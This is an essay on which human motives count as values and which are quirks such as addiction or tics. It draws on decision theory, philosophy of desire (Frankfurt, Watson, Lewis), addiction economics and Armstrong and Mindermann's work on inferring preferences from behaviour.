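# Which human motives count as values: separating quirks such as impulsiveness and addiction from what a person really wants

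## What does it mean to ask whether a quirk belongs to a person's values?

People act from many motives, but they care about only some of what they do. A woman may work late for a promotion she has wanted for years, then spend an hour on the train home playing a phone game she doesn't enjoy. Ethicists, philosophers of action and welfare economists (who judge policies by how well off they leave people) have to decide which of a person's motives to treat as her values and which to set aside as accidents of habit, temperament or illness. This decision is hardest to avoid when listing a person's values, because each motive must be either included or left out.

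Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital currency, raised the problem in 2011 in an online discussion of whether human values are simple or complex. One participant had argued that human brains hold a lot of accidental detail, so nobody should expect a faithful summary of what humans want to be short. Wei Dai answered that some of the detail is surely irrelevant, such as the random cursing of a person with Tourette syndrome (a neurological condition that causes involuntary movements and sounds) or exactly how easily some people become addicted to gambling.

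Hardly anyone would claim that the cursing expresses what the person wants. The gambling example is harder. Wei Dai was referring to a susceptibility, meaning how little gambling it takes before a particular person can't stop, rather than to gambling or the desire to gamble. A man may enjoy betting, and want to bet tonight, without caring how quickly he came to depend on it. Deciding that the susceptibility isn't one of his values therefore doesn't settle whether betting is.

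A man might bet online most evenings, block the betting site every Monday, and unblock it by Thursday. Any theory of what people value has to cover whether betting is one of his values, and theories differ on this question.

### Utility functions and what goes into them

The usual format for such a list is a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number so that a consistent chooser always prefers the option with the higher expected number. An option's expected number is the average of the numbers for its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

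In his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes someone choosing between a small central flat at £800 a month and a larger suburban one at £600. She gives the central flat +2 for location, −1 for size and −3 for cost, a total of −2. The suburban flat gets −2, +3 and −1, a total of 0, so she should take it. Then she adds two rows to her table, one for the short commute and one for getting up later, each worth +1 to the central flat and −1 to the suburban one. The central flat now wins by 0 to −2, although nothing about her or the flats has changed, because she has counted location three times.

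So the answer depends on which items deserve their own row, and we can't settle that by arithmetic. Schwarz suggests a partial check. If someone cares about a thing for its own sake, more of it should be an improvement whenever everything else she cares about stays the same. The bettor could imagine an extra evening of betting that loses him no money or sleep and causes no trouble at home. He might well give different answers on different days about whether that would be an improvement.

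Extracting a utility function from a person means working backwards from evidence about the person to the numbers the function assigns. Economists traditionally start from revealed preference, which an observer infers from what someone chooses. If someone takes a suburban flat when she could have had a central one, the suburban flat gets the higher number. An economist might want such a function to compare two policies by the preferences of the people they affect, and a doctor or trustee might want at least a rough one when deciding for somebody who cannot decide. The participants in Wei Dai's discussion were worried about artificial intelligence. They were asking what goals to give a machine that might become very powerful, and whether anyone could write those goals out by hand.

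A utility function can be used to predict or explain what a person does, or to guide someone who wants to act on that person's behalf. According to *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, writers up to the early twentieth century widely understood utility as a psychological quantity, often pleasure and the absence of pain. Schwarz uses the word for a measure of whatever the agent desires. In his chapter *Utility*, he considers a person whose abusive partner manipulates her into doing things that hurt or degrade her. Her acts may fit her desires, since she strongly desires to please the partner, and a utility function in Schwarz's sense includes that desire whether or not it is good for her. Such a function is suited to prediction and explanation. For the bettor, it would have to include the pull of the site, which is part of why he is back on it by Thursday. Someone who wants to act on his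 behalf needs a function that assigns high numbers to outcomes worth bringing about for his sake. Wei Dai's question is about this second function, and decision theory alone does not answer it.

### Tendencies, desires and values

A tendency is any stable disposition to behave in a certain way, whether or not the person cares about the result. A quirk is a tendency that is a candidate for exclusion from the person's values, such as a tic or a proneness to gambling addiction. Calling something a quirk doesn't settle whether it should be excluded. A value is something the person cares about for its own sake, though theories differ on what it means to care about something.

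*The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011), by the psychiatrist and essayist Scott Alexander, then writing as Yvain, describes a robot that has a tendency and nothing more. It rolls forward, scans with a camera, and fires a laser wherever the blue reading passes a threshold. Anyone watching would conclude that its purpose is to rid the world of blue things. Alexander then puts it in a room with a grey projector that casts a blue hologram. The robot fires at the hologram, to no effect, and ignores the projector, although destroying the projector would remove the blue. Next he fits a lens that inverts colours. The robot neither resists the lens nor corrects for it, and starts shooting at yellow objects. Finally, he gives it human-level intelligence in a side module and teaches it how holograms work. This doesn't change what the laser fires at, and the module gains only the ability to be ashamed of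 it.

Alexander calls the robot "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer", and thinks that if there was ever a goal, it belonged to whoever built the robot. One could make the original description fit by saying that the robot minimizes whatever its current visual system registers as blue, except holograms, but he regards this as overfitting a curve.

Humans differ from the robot in ways that may matter. One commenter on the essay pointed out that you can ask a human what he wants, and that he may answer by deferring to a wiser version of himself. Another commenter responded by imagining a robot that can also talk. When asked what it wants, this robot thoughtfully replies that it wants to be smarter and nicer to strangers, then goes back to firing its laser at blue things. It is hard to say whether the robot's answer or its behavior is better evidence of what it wants. A similar difficulty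 arises when the bettor explains on Monday why he is blocking the site.

Alexander also tried the curve-fitting on a human being, in *Tendencies in reflective equilibrium* (2011). (Reflective equilibrium is the state people reach by adjusting their particular judgments and general principles until the two agree.) He imagines Bob, who recommends ten years in prison for a homeless man who steals $1,000 and later, having forgotten that answer, five years for a hedge fund manager who steals $1,000,000. An equation could reproduce Bob's sentences if it had enough terms, including how much he has eaten in the past six hours and whether the local team has been winning. Alexander is reluctant to call the equation a preference, because Bob would be horrified to see it and would have surgeons cut it out of his brain if they could. In the comments, Wei Dai raised the opposite case, a tendency that persists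 after the person has thought about it. Suppose someone slaps himself by reflex whenever he sees red, decides on reflection that he shouldn't, and cannot get rid of the reflex. It would be odd to conclude that he prefers being slapped.

Reflexes and simple programs are easy cases, though, since they involve no planning. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man in a state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees is off, though not in order to hear anything. Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, stress that this man acts intentionally. He will enter a room because he believes there are radios inside, and stay out if he believes they are wired with explosives. They agree with Quinn that he has no reason to turn the radios on. They also deny that he desires to, because on their view a desire that gives someone a reason must dispose him to feel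 attracted to the thing desired, and this man feels no such attraction. The many philosophers who define desire by its role in producing action would have to say that he does desire to. The entry on desire in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports another objection to such definitions, from Dennis Stampe. A tennis player who doesn't want to double fault can, through nerves, become disposed to serve in just the way she believes will make her double fault.

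The bettor presumably feels attracted to the bet, at least on Thursday, so he has a desire on either account. But desiring something is not enough to make it a value. People feel drawn to cigarettes, one more drink or a cutting remark, and many would say they see no worth in these things. How much their word should count is a separate question.

### A trait as goal and a trait as circumstance

A trait that isn't one of a person's values can still affect what he should do. Suppose friends invite the bettor to dinner at a casino. In invented numbers, the dinner is worth +3 to him, losing the month's rent is worth −20, and staying at home is worth 0. If he goes, there is a 30% chance that he drifts to the tables and loses the rent. Assuming he places no value on betting itself, going has an expected utility of 3 + 0.3 × (−20) = −3, so he should stay at home. A colleague with the same values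 but only a 5% chance of drifting to the tables gets 3 + 0.05 × (−20) = 2, so he should go. The bettor's impulse to gamble changes the calculation by raising the probability that he loses the rent, while the value he places on each outcome stays the same.

Now assume that betting is among his values, worth +15 on a night when he plays. The sum becomes 3 + 0.3 × (15 − 20) = 1.5, so a helper who takes this view should book the table. The man and his habits are the same in both calculations. The only change is that his gambling now counts as one of the plan's aims rather than as a circumstance the plan must allow for.

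Wei Dai's claim that such quirks are "not relevant" is therefore plausible only if it is about a person's goals. Exactly how easily a man becomes addicted looks absurd on a list of things he cares about, but a sensible adviser would want to know it. Similarly, someone with a tic that makes him curse may place no value on cursing and still do well to warn a new employer about it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) recounts an example devised by Gary Watson and taken up by Michael Smith. A squash player has just lost, and he is prone to irrational anger that could lead him to smash his opponent's face with the racquet, so he has good reason not to cross the court and shake hands. Some theories tie a person's reasons to what he would be moved to do if he were fully rational. A fully rational player would have no such temper and therefore no motive for keeping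 away, so these theories wrongly imply that the actual player has no reason to keep away. Smith responds by treating the rational self as an adviser instead of an example to copy. The adviser would take the player's anger into account, without adopting its aims, and would want him to stay where he is. Matthew Bedke points out that nobody has explained why a more rational self should have any desires about what the actual one does.

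Prediction is more awkward when the person predicting is the one who will act. White (2020), in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, imagines a friend who comes into a large sum and announces that he will probably gamble it away at the track. The friend agrees that saving it or repairing his home would be better, but says he is only predicting what anyone who knows him would predict. White finds something wrong with this attitude, because the friend is speculating about something that is his to decide. But ruling out all such predictions would go too far. Someone who can predict that he will say something cruel if he calls his mother on Mother's Day arguably does better not to call, even though he could call and be kind.

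White's solution depends partly on timing. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi had argued that a forecast of what you are about to choose is irrelevant to that choice. If you are deciding whether to get up, the probability that you will stay in bed counts neither for nor against getting up. White accepts this argument but observes that it does not apply to forecasts of later choices. So on Monday the bettor may consider how likely he is to bet on Thursday when deciding whether to block the site, but on Thursday evening he may not use that likelihood as an excuse to bet. White also bans opportunism, meaning that people may not exploit their own expected failings to pursue interests they would have to set aside if they were better or stronger. For example, the bettor could not justify spending the rent on a good dinner tonight by reasoning that it will be gone by Friday anyway.

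All this concerns conduct that is up to the person. White notes that the tension would vanish for compulsive or unintentional behaviour, which a person can plan around as they would an illness. A tic is a circumstance in this sense. Whether unblocking the site on Thursday is one too depends on how much control the man has, which is partly a factual question about addiction. Ethicists dispute a broader version of the issue as actualism versus possibilism. In *Actualism, Possibilism, and the Nature of Consequentialism*, Cohen and Timmerman describe it as a debate over whether facts about what a person would freely do help determine what he is obliged to do. The question is easier for the bettor's wife or his bank, since neither evades any responsibility by treating what he does on Thursdays as predictable.

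### The candidate criteria

A helper who knows everything about the man's habits would still need some way to decide whether betting belongs among his goals. The main proposals are these:

- Behaviour: a tendency is a value if the person's choices keep steering towards its object when circumstances change.
- Endorsement: a desire belongs to a person's values if, on consideration, he approves of being moved by it.
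- Reflection: his values are whatever he would want if he were better informed, calmer and more coherent, an idea that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky developed under the name extrapolated volition.
- Brain mechanism: an impulse counts or fails to count according to the process that produces it, for instance one that generates craving without enjoyment.
- Self-binding: a person shows what he values when he restricts or penalizes his own later choices, as the bettor does every Monday.
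- Self-report: the person's own account of the impulse, including whether he experiences it as his or as something that happens to him, settles its status.

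## Can behaviour alone show which tendencies are values?

Behaviour alone can't show what a man values, though it has the advantage that anyone can check it. Suppose the bettor leaves the site unblocked for a month and bets on 24 evenings out of 30. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed that we need an extra premise about how he gets from what he wants to what he does before we can conclude that he values betting, and that no amount of watching him will supply it. The paper is about machines that learn human goals by observation, but its argument also applies to an economist or a worried wife.

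### Four men who bet on 80% of evenings

People don't choose the same way every time. Economists and computer scientists often allow for this with the logistic rule, under which a person is more likely, but not certain, to choose the option with the stronger pull. If the pull of betting exceeds the pull of staying away by v, a man bets with probability 1/(1 + e^(−v)). This probability is 50% when the pulls are equal and climbs towards 100% as v grows. If he bets on 80% of evenings, the odds that he bets are four to one, so v must be the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.386.

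That number is only the total pull towards betting, and several different men could produce it. The keen man is rational apart from random slips, and betting is worth 1.386 more to him than an evening without it. For the reluctant man, betting is worth 1 less than staying away, but at nine o'clock his phone shows him the odds on tonight's match, and this cue adds 2.386 to the pull. The indifferent man doesn't care either way, and the cue adds the whole 1.386. The perverse man values staying away 1.386 more than betting, but he follows the logistic rule backwards, so he tends to pick the option he likes less.

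A helper who is thinking of blocking the site for good needs to know which of them he is dealing with:

| The man | Worth of betting, compared with staying away | Push from the cue | Share of evenings he bets | Gain per evening from a permanent block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keen | +1.386 | 0 | 80% | −1.11 |
| Reluctant | −1 | +2.386 | 80% | +0.80 |
| Indifferent | 0 | +1.386 | 80% | 0 |
| Perverse | −1.386 | 0 (rule reversed) | 80% | +1.11 |

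The last column is the worth of betting multiplied by −0.8. This calculation treats the randomness as mistakes. If the randomness came from changes of mood instead, the keen man would lose more.

The record of the thirty evenings fits the perverse man exactly as well as it fits the keen man. Nobody would seriously propose the perverse man, but whoever rules him out must be relying on something other than that record.

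An experimenter might stop the nine o'clock message. The keen man would still bet on 80% of evenings, while the indifferent man would drop to 50% and the reluctant man to 27%. If the real man drops to 27%, he could be reluctant, but he could also be someone who enjoys betting when the odds are in front of him and finds it a chore when he has to look for them. For such a man, betting is worth 1.386 with the message and −1 without it, and apart from the usual slips he makes no mistake in either case.

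### The planner and the reward

Armstrong and Mindermann's result covers every manoeuvre of this kind. They divide behaviour into a reward function and a planner. The reward function represents what the person wants by assigning a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each situation. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, which is a complete list of what the person would do in every situation. It includes the person's cleverness, biases and lapses. A planner and a reward function are compatible with someone if the planner, applied to that reward function, returns the policy the person actually follows.

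The observer is generously assumed to know the man's whole policy in advance, as well as how the world responds to each action. He can therefore predict everything the man will do in any circumstances. This includes whatever the man says about his betting, since talking is also behaviour.

If the observer assumes nothing about the planner, every reward function is compatible with every policy. This is because one possible planner ignores the reward function it is given and always returns the bettor's actual policy. His behaviour is therefore consistent with caring only about stamps and being extraordinarily bad at pursuing them.

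The answer matters to a helper that has to act on it. The helper's regret is how far it falls short of the best it could have done for the man's true reward function. Everitt and colleagues (2017) studied a helper that sees only a corrupted version of the reward, and showed that whatever it does, there is some reward function on which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible. Armstrong and Mindermann extend this result to a helper that sees only behaviour.

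Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that preferring simple explanations isn't enough to identify a person's values from behaviour. This answers the usual objection to results of this sort, which is that endless hypotheses fit any set of data, scientists manage by preferring the simple ones, and the stamp explanation is needlessly complicated. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward together by the length of the shortest computer program that writes them out, known as Kolmogorov complexity. They then describe three absurd accounts that are about as simple, by this measure, as any account can be.

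In one of these accounts, the man wants nothing. His reward is zero everywhere, and his planner produces his actual policy whatever his reward is. In another, he succeeds perfectly, because his reward is 1 for whatever he does and 0 for anything else, and his planner is "greedy", meaning that it always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The third account reverses both parts, so he hates everything he does and his planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. The indifferent, keen and perverse bettors are milder versions of these three.

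None of the three absurd accounts can be much longer than the shortest compatible account. In any compatible account, however sensible, applying the planner to the reward yields the policy, so a program that writes out the account needs only a few extra lines to write out the policy. A few more lines turn the policy into any of the three absurd accounts.

Suppose we take the most sensible description of the bettor anyone can devise, flip the sign of every number in his reward function, and have the planner flip the signs back before using them. The behaviour is the same and the program is hardly any longer. So we can't distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite by preferring the simpler program.

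Armstrong and Mindermann give reasons for thinking that the sensible description is longer than the absurd ones, but they offer this only as a conjecture. A sensible description has to specify how strong each of a person's errors is, and the strength varies from case to case. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and more so for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as an error. American and Indian subjects explained the same conduct in systematically different ways, and even one person's report of his own values can change with the order of the questions. A description that settles these matters contains information that the policy doesn't. They add that people have looked for a formula for thousands of years without success, which they consider suggestive but not proof.

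The argument about signs doesn't depend on the conjecture, because even if the sensible account were as short as any other, its opposite would be just as short.

All of this assumes a "reasonable" programming language, because the length of a program depends on the language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible account of the bettor is the single character 0 and every rival needs a very long program. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that simple operations, such as reversing a sign, have short programs. They also try other measures of simplicity, but counting a program's running time doesn't help the sensible account, and neither does limiting the complexity of the planner alone or the reward alone. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex would exclude the three absurd accounts but allow mixtures of them.

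Yet people judge what others want all the time, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that humans share assumptions about what people tend to want and what counts as a lapse, and that these don't come from observation alone. They call them normative assumptions.

Their result applies to observers who see only behaviour, so there may still be a fact about what someone wants. They illustrate this with a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and think, based on his confidence, that his cards are better. These opposite motives lead to the same call. If Alice were a computer program, someone could read the code to see whether she was estimating from the cards or from Bob's manner. But they would have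 to be sure that a variable labelled as a card estimate really was one, and brains don't have even the labels.

### Two theories of smoking

Economists have faced the same difficulty with cigarettes, where tax policy depends on whether smokers really want to smoke. In 1988, Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy proposed that addicts plan ahead. Their rational addict knows that smoking today will make smoking tomorrow more rewarding and later life worse. He weighs these effects along with the pleasure and the price, and smokes only if he judges it worthwhile overall. On this account, his smoking shows what he wants, just as his choice of flat would.

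The theory predicts that a rational addict who learns that cigarettes will cost more next year will cut down before the price rises, because expecting to smoke less later makes smoking less worthwhile now. Becker, Grossman and Murphy (1994) found this pattern in American cigarette sales between 1955 and 1985. In 2001 Gruber and Köszegi questioned the test in *Is Addiction “Rational”?*. Smokers could hardly have known next year's prices, since only 8 of 160 state tax changes between 1973 and 1996 were enacted at least a year ahead. Sales are also a poor guide to smoking when people can stock up. In November 1988 California announced a 25-cent tax rise that would start in January. Monthly sales rose from 6.68 packs a head in November to 8.71 in December, then fell to around 6.

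Gruber and Köszegi looked instead at the period between a tax rise becoming law and taking effect, and measured how much people smoked rather than how much shops bought. From 1989, birth certificates in most states recorded how much the mother smoked, which gave them about four million observations a year. Mothers smoked less once a tax rise had become law, even before it took effect. The estimate implies that an announced price rise of 10% cut smoking by a little under 2%. Women giving birth aren't typical smokers, but the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that smokers never look ahead.

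Smokers who respond to an announced tax aren't necessarily rational addicts. Gruber and Köszegi proposed a rival theory in which smokers look ahead but have present bias, meaning that they discount everything after the current period by an extra fraction. Such a smoker sincerely plans to cut down next month, then changes his mind when next month comes. He also responds to an announced tax, for much the same reason as the rational addict. The size of the response at different distances in time from the tax could in principle separate the theories, but the whole estimated effect was only 2.3 times its standard error, too imprecise to divide up. Gruber and Köszegi say they could not tell the theories apart with their data.

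The two theories imply very different cigarette taxes. If smokers are rational addicts, a government should tax cigarettes only for the harm they do to other people, which one widely cited analysis put at about 33 cents a pack, leaving out second-hand smoke and low birth weight. Gruber notes in *Smoking Internalities* that on this view the best tax might be lower than the one in force in 1995, partly because smokers who die early never collect the pensions they paid for. If smokers have present bias, the harm they do themselves counts too, and Gruber and Köszegi value the life lost at $30.45 a pack.

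Only part of this belongs in the tax, since the smoker already takes most of it into account. If the smoker has a modest bias, valuing everything after the current month 10% less, the extra tax is between $0.33 and $2.89 a pack, depending on how quickly the habit fades and how strongly past smoking drives present smoking. Smokers adjusted to past tax changes too fast for the lowest figures to be plausible, so Gruber and Köszegi settle on at least about a dollar. The average American cigarette tax at the time was 65 cents.

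Gruber and Köszegi also cite some evidence from outside the price data, a survey of American high-school seniors who smoked more than a pack a day. Five years later, 72% of those who had expected to be smoking still smoked, as did 74% of those who had expected not to. Rational addicts should forecast their own smoking better than that, although some of the seniors may only have said what adults wanted to hear.

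Better data could show that a smoker gives the present extra weight, but not that doing so is a mistake. Gruber and Köszegi judge welfare by the smoker's long-run preferences, observing that he would vote according to them on a tax due to start tomorrow. That choice is reasonable, but the data don't require it, since a smoker who sided with his present self could accept all their measurements and still reject the tax.

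### The gun to the head

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks a large enough incentive can settle the question. In *The Economics of Szasz* (2006), he defended the psychiatrist Thomas Szasz, who held that mental illness is a myth. Economists explain what people do by their preferences and constraints, and Caplan counts most physical disease as a constraint. A paralysed woman can't walk, whatever she wants, but an alcoholic can stop drinking, so Caplan describes him as having an unusually strong preference for alcohol over work and family.

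For doubtful cases he proposes the Gun-to-the-Head Test: "Can we change a person's behavior purely by changing his incentives?" If an alcoholic puts down the glass when someone points a gun at him, he could have stayed sober all along. If the threat makes no difference, he very probably couldn't have.

Caplan argues that real incentives, though milder than a gun, are often enough to change what addicts do. Consumption of hard drugs falls noticeably when the price rises. Citing Higgins and Petry (1999), he also reports that a high percentage of heavy users of alcohol and drugs will stop abruptly for a moderate sum in contingency management, a treatment that pays people for staying off a drug. This counts against the view that an addict has no more control over his drinking than a paralysed woman has over her legs, and it bears on how much control the bettor has on Thursday.

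It is much weaker evidence of what he values. Suppose a clinic pays the bettor to stay off the site, and the payment is worth 3 to him. The total pull falls from 1.386 to −1.614, and he bets on 17% of evenings. This is true of the keen man, the reluctant man and the indifferent man, because the payment is subtracted from the same total. Threatening them with a gun works like a very large payment and brings all three close to zero. Only the perverse man differs, because his backwards rule would now have him bet on 99% of evenings, but assuming that he also dislikes money could remove this difference.

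Caplan also points out that heavy drinkers have good reason to express regret whether or not they feel it, because regret softens other people's judgment. Alexander discussed this idea as the Cynic's Theory in *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?* (2009). His first objection was that people struggle in private too. He had tried techniques against procrastination without telling anyone. But a cynic can answer that people fool others best by fooling themselves, and Alexander concluded that the cynic and his opponent then no longer disagree about what happens. Both think the conscious mind produces the regret and something else produces the drinking, but they differ over which to call the real preference. Alexander sided with the conscious mind because it can reason and has some concern for morality.

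Readers of the post argued about obsessive-compulsive disorder, which makes people repeat rituals such as checking a lock. One suggested on Caplan's behalf that people with the disorder have an unusual taste for certainty. Others replied that some people need to lock the door exactly nine times and would be distressed by eleven, which a wish to be surer would not explain. Someone could still credit them with a taste for the number nine. Another reader remarked that if "prefer" is used that loosely, a willow prefers to lean with the wind. Like the greedy planner, this kind of explanation assigns a reward to whatever happens.

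Alexander has also attacked the test directly. In *Contra Caplan on Mental Illness* (2015), he compared a woman with depression and attention problems to an executive with flu. Both go home early, fail to concentrate and spend the evening in bed, yet Caplan attributes the woman's behaviour to preference and the executive's to constraint. Caplan replied in *Scott Alexander on Mental Illness*, on the economics site Econlib, that flu changes both preferences and constraints. When he is ill, he said, he wants to lift weights less and can't lift as much.

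Alexander (2020), in *Contra Contra Contra Caplan On Psych*, replied that nobody with flu cares about the weights. He then gave examples of symptoms that people could suppress under threat. When he had shingles he scratched himself constantly, but he would have sat on his hands at gunpoint. He thinks he could hold back a cough at gunpoint too. A person with a migraine would go to a loud, bright party to save her life. By Caplan's test, shingles is therefore a new preference for scratching. The cursing in Tourette syndrome would also count as a preference if the person could hold it back for a minute when enough depended on it.

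He uses invented numbers to explain what the gun does. A woman has looked forward to her child's wedding for years, and her desire to attend has a strength of 100. A migraine gives her an urge of strength 200 to stay in a dark room, so she misses the wedding and is miserable about it. If she were threatened with death, at strength 9,999, unless she went, she would go. This would show that her urge is weaker than 9,999, but not whether she would rather have been at the wedding.

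In a later essay, *Sure, Whatever, Let's Try Another Contra Caplan On Mental Illness*, Alexander doubts that preferences and constraints are separate. He imagines running a comfortable 5 km, after which a demon threatens to kill him unless he runs another kilometre, and then another. He manages both in mounting pain, struggles through a further 100 metres, and collapses on the next 100. By Caplan's test, he only preferred not to run the first 7.1 km, and was unable to run after that. But the difficulty was of the same kind throughout and increased gradually.

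Alexander also mentions a man in a psychotic state who keeps attacking armed police after they warn him they will shoot. An actual gun doesn't stop him, so under the test, his behaviour suggests a constraint. Caplan could say that the man preferred attacking the police to staying alive, but then no behaviour could count against Caplan's view.

Caplan could accept most of these cases and say that by "preference" he means anything an incentive can outweigh. That definition works well for predicting the effects of an alcohol tax. But it counts both the itch and the wedding as preferences, and a helper needs to tell them apart.

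### Assumptions that break the tie

Researchers who infer wants from behaviour therefore have to make assumptions about error. A common assumption is that all errors are random, as in the logistic rule with nothing added. This works for a man who occasionally presses the wrong button, but if he makes the same mistake every evening, the method treats it as a preference. It therefore always classifies our bettor as the keen man.

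Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) specify particular kinds of error instead, such as looking only a few steps ahead or discounting the future too steeply. Their method estimates a person's preferences and errors together by finding the combination that makes the observed choices most probable. Armstrong and Mindermann mention similar work by Cundy and Filan on errors that arise when people break a plan into smaller plans, and by Hula and colleagues on impulsiveness in simple economic games.

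Such an assumption lets us separate the bettor's values from his impulses. Suppose a message on his phone can push him towards betting but can't change what betting is worth to him, and that, apart from that push, he tends to choose what he values more. We can then infer his values from the evenings without the message. He bets on 27% of them, so betting is worth about 1 less to him than staying away, and the message accounts for the rest of the pull on ordinary evenings, about 2.386. We have only assumed, though, that he isn't someone who enjoys betting only when the odds are in front of him. If the message does make the evening more fun for him, a helper who blocks it will take away something he values. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a wrong model can lead to disastrous decisions made with great confidence.

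The assumption also determines what counts as manipulation. Suppose the betting firm designed the nine o'clock message to get him back on the site. Armstrong and Mindermann say that someone overrides a person's reward function by putting him in a situation where his habits serve that function badly. By this definition, the firm overrides the reluctant man's values but provides a service to the man who likes betting with the odds in front of him. We can't apply the definition until we have settled what he wants.

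Another approach treats apparent errors as efficient shortcuts taken by a mind with limited time and memory. If so, knowing which shortcuts are efficient would help us infer the goals they serve. Armstrong and Mindermann think this would be extremely hard to do in practice. They also object that the approach wrongly assumes that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn people's errors from data instead of listing them beforehand. Armstrong and Mindermann, who discussed an early version of the work, called it a promising first try. The method starts from a planner that makes only random errors and adjusts it to fit someone whose errors are systematic. This requires assuming that people are not very far from rational, which is enough to rule out the perverse man.

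The method can also learn a planner from examples in which the reward is already known. With enough of these, it could learn how a particular person goes wrong and use that to infer what he wants in other cases. For the bettor, someone would first have to say whether betting was what he wanted on at least some evenings, and the obvious person to ask is the bettor himself.

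## Is a desire part of my values only if I want to have it?

If asked on a Monday whether he wants to bet, the bettor may say that he does but wishes he didn't. His wish is a second-order desire, a desire about one of his own desires. The criterion of endorsement uses such desires to sort motives, so a craving he would rather be without isn't one of his values, however often he gives in to it. The best-known source of this criterion is Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, which Watson (1982) reprinted in *Free Will* alongside his own reply.

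### Three addicts

Frankfurt asked what makes someone a person and when a person's will is free. His account comes close to giving a test for values, though he didn't set out to define them.

Frankfurt uses "will" for the desire that actually moves someone to act. People can want to have a desire without wanting it to be their will. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats drug addicts and thinks he would help them more if he knew what the craving felt like. The doctor wants to want the drug, but he doesn't want to take it and may even arrange things so that he can't. Frankfurt's term for wanting a particular desire to be one's will is "second-order volition".

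Frankfurt then describes three men with the same physical addiction, all of whom will take the drug whatever they think about it. The unwilling addict hates his addiction. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants to act on the desire to refrain. Frankfurt says that this makes the desire to refrain more truly his own, and that he can sensibly complain that the force driving him to the drug isn't his. The willing addict is delighted with his condition, and would try to revive the craving if it began to fade. The third man, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, may be clever about getting the drug and may even have some desire to refrain, but he doesn't care which of his desires moves him.

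If endorsement decides what a person values, the drug is a value for the willing addict but not for the unwilling one. The wanton is a problem for this view because he endorses nothing, so strictly he has no values at all. Frankfurt counts all very young children as wantons, along with animals, yet someone looking after a baby has plenty of evidence of what it wants.

On Monday the bettor resembles the unwilling addict. On Thursday, looking at the odds, he may still wish he weren't betting, or he may not think about it. Or he may feel entitled to some fun and be glad of the urge. Frankfurt says that someone with an unresolved conflict among his second-order desires is in danger of having no second-order volition. But a man who rejects the urge on Monday and welcomes it on Thursday has made up his mind each day, and Frankfurt gives no rule for choosing which day's decision counts.

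In 1989, David Lewis used a similar idea to define valuing something as desiring to desire it. His example was a thoughtful addict who desires his high, hates desiring it, and would like to desire an ordinary sober state instead. Lewis concludes that the addict values the sober state, although he doesn't desire it. The definition is part of a larger theory, on which something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions (Lewis 1999, *Dispositional theories of value*).

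Frankfurt holds that nobody can want a desire to move him unless he already has that desire. Lewis's definition has no such requirement. If the bettor has no desire to spend an evening with his children but wishes he did, then by Lewis's definition he values such evenings, which seems right. But Frankfurt's doctor wants to desire the drug, and it seems wrong to say that he values the drug. Nor does a man value golf just because he wishes, for the sake of his career, that he liked it. The definition works better if we count only desires that someone wants to have for their own sake.

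### Why should the higher desire win?

People sometimes feel that their own reactions don't represent them. The post *stanovich on cev* quotes the psychologist Keith Stanovich's example that people may recoil from a disfigured face despite a lifetime of commitment to inclusion. It is natural to side with the commitment over the flinch, but Watson asks what entitles us to side with a desire merely because it is about another desire.

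His objection is that second-order desires are still desires, so adding them to a conflict only adds more competing desires. Someone could also be a wanton about his second-order desires, not caring which of them wins. Suppose the bettor wants to bet but also wants to be rid of that desire. Then he notices how prim he has become and wishes he could stop disapproving of it. If a higher desire always overrules a lower one, this third-order wish puts betting back among his values, at least until he forms a further desire about that wish.

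Frankfurt saw that the series of higher-order desires could go on forever, and remarked that only common sense and "a saving fatigue" prevent people from continuing it. But he thought a person could stop without being arbitrary. If a man wants, without reservation, to be moved by the desire to concentrate on his work, he can say there is no further question of whether he wants to want this, because his commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels.

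Watson thinks this answer either fails or gives up the theory. If a decisive commitment is just a refusal to move to a higher level of desire, it is arbitrary. If the commitment itself gives a desire its special standing, the theory doesn't need the levels, because people can commit themselves directly to a course of action. Norris (2010), in *Frankfurt on Second-Order Desires and the Concept of a Person*, also finds Frankfurt's stopping point makeshift. He adds that a commitment strong enough to end all further questioning seems to leave the person little freedom to review it.

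The regress matters in practice because third-order desires are fairly common, though hardly anyone has fourth-order ones. Consider a woman from a strict family who loves dancing, is ashamed of loving it, and wishes she could get over the shame. Most people would side with her love of dancing and her wish against her shame. The wish's higher order can't be their only reason, since they would probably still side with the dancing if she had never formed the wish.

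Frankfurt also concedes that people can form second-order volitions without thinking seriously about what is at stake. He treats these volitions as preferences and places no restriction on the grounds for them. A man might therefore disown his love of music in a fit of self-disgust, and by this criterion it would not count as one of his values.

### Preferences among preferences

In 1974, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey tried to describe the unwilling addict in terms of decision theory. In his version of the theory, people rank propositions by how much they would like them to be true. "I bet tonight" and "I prefer staying in to betting" are both propositions, so both can have a place in the same ranking. A gambler may therefore prefer betting to staying in and also prefer to have the opposite preference.

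A later objection to Jeffrey's model is that a minimally rational person must prefer the preferences she actually has. In a simple version of the argument, betting tonight is worth 5 to the bettor, staying in is worth 3, and his preference matters only because it determines what he does. If he preferred staying in, he would stay in and get 3. Because he prefers betting, he bets and gets 5. So by his current values, the preference for betting is the better one to have. Other numbers give the same result.

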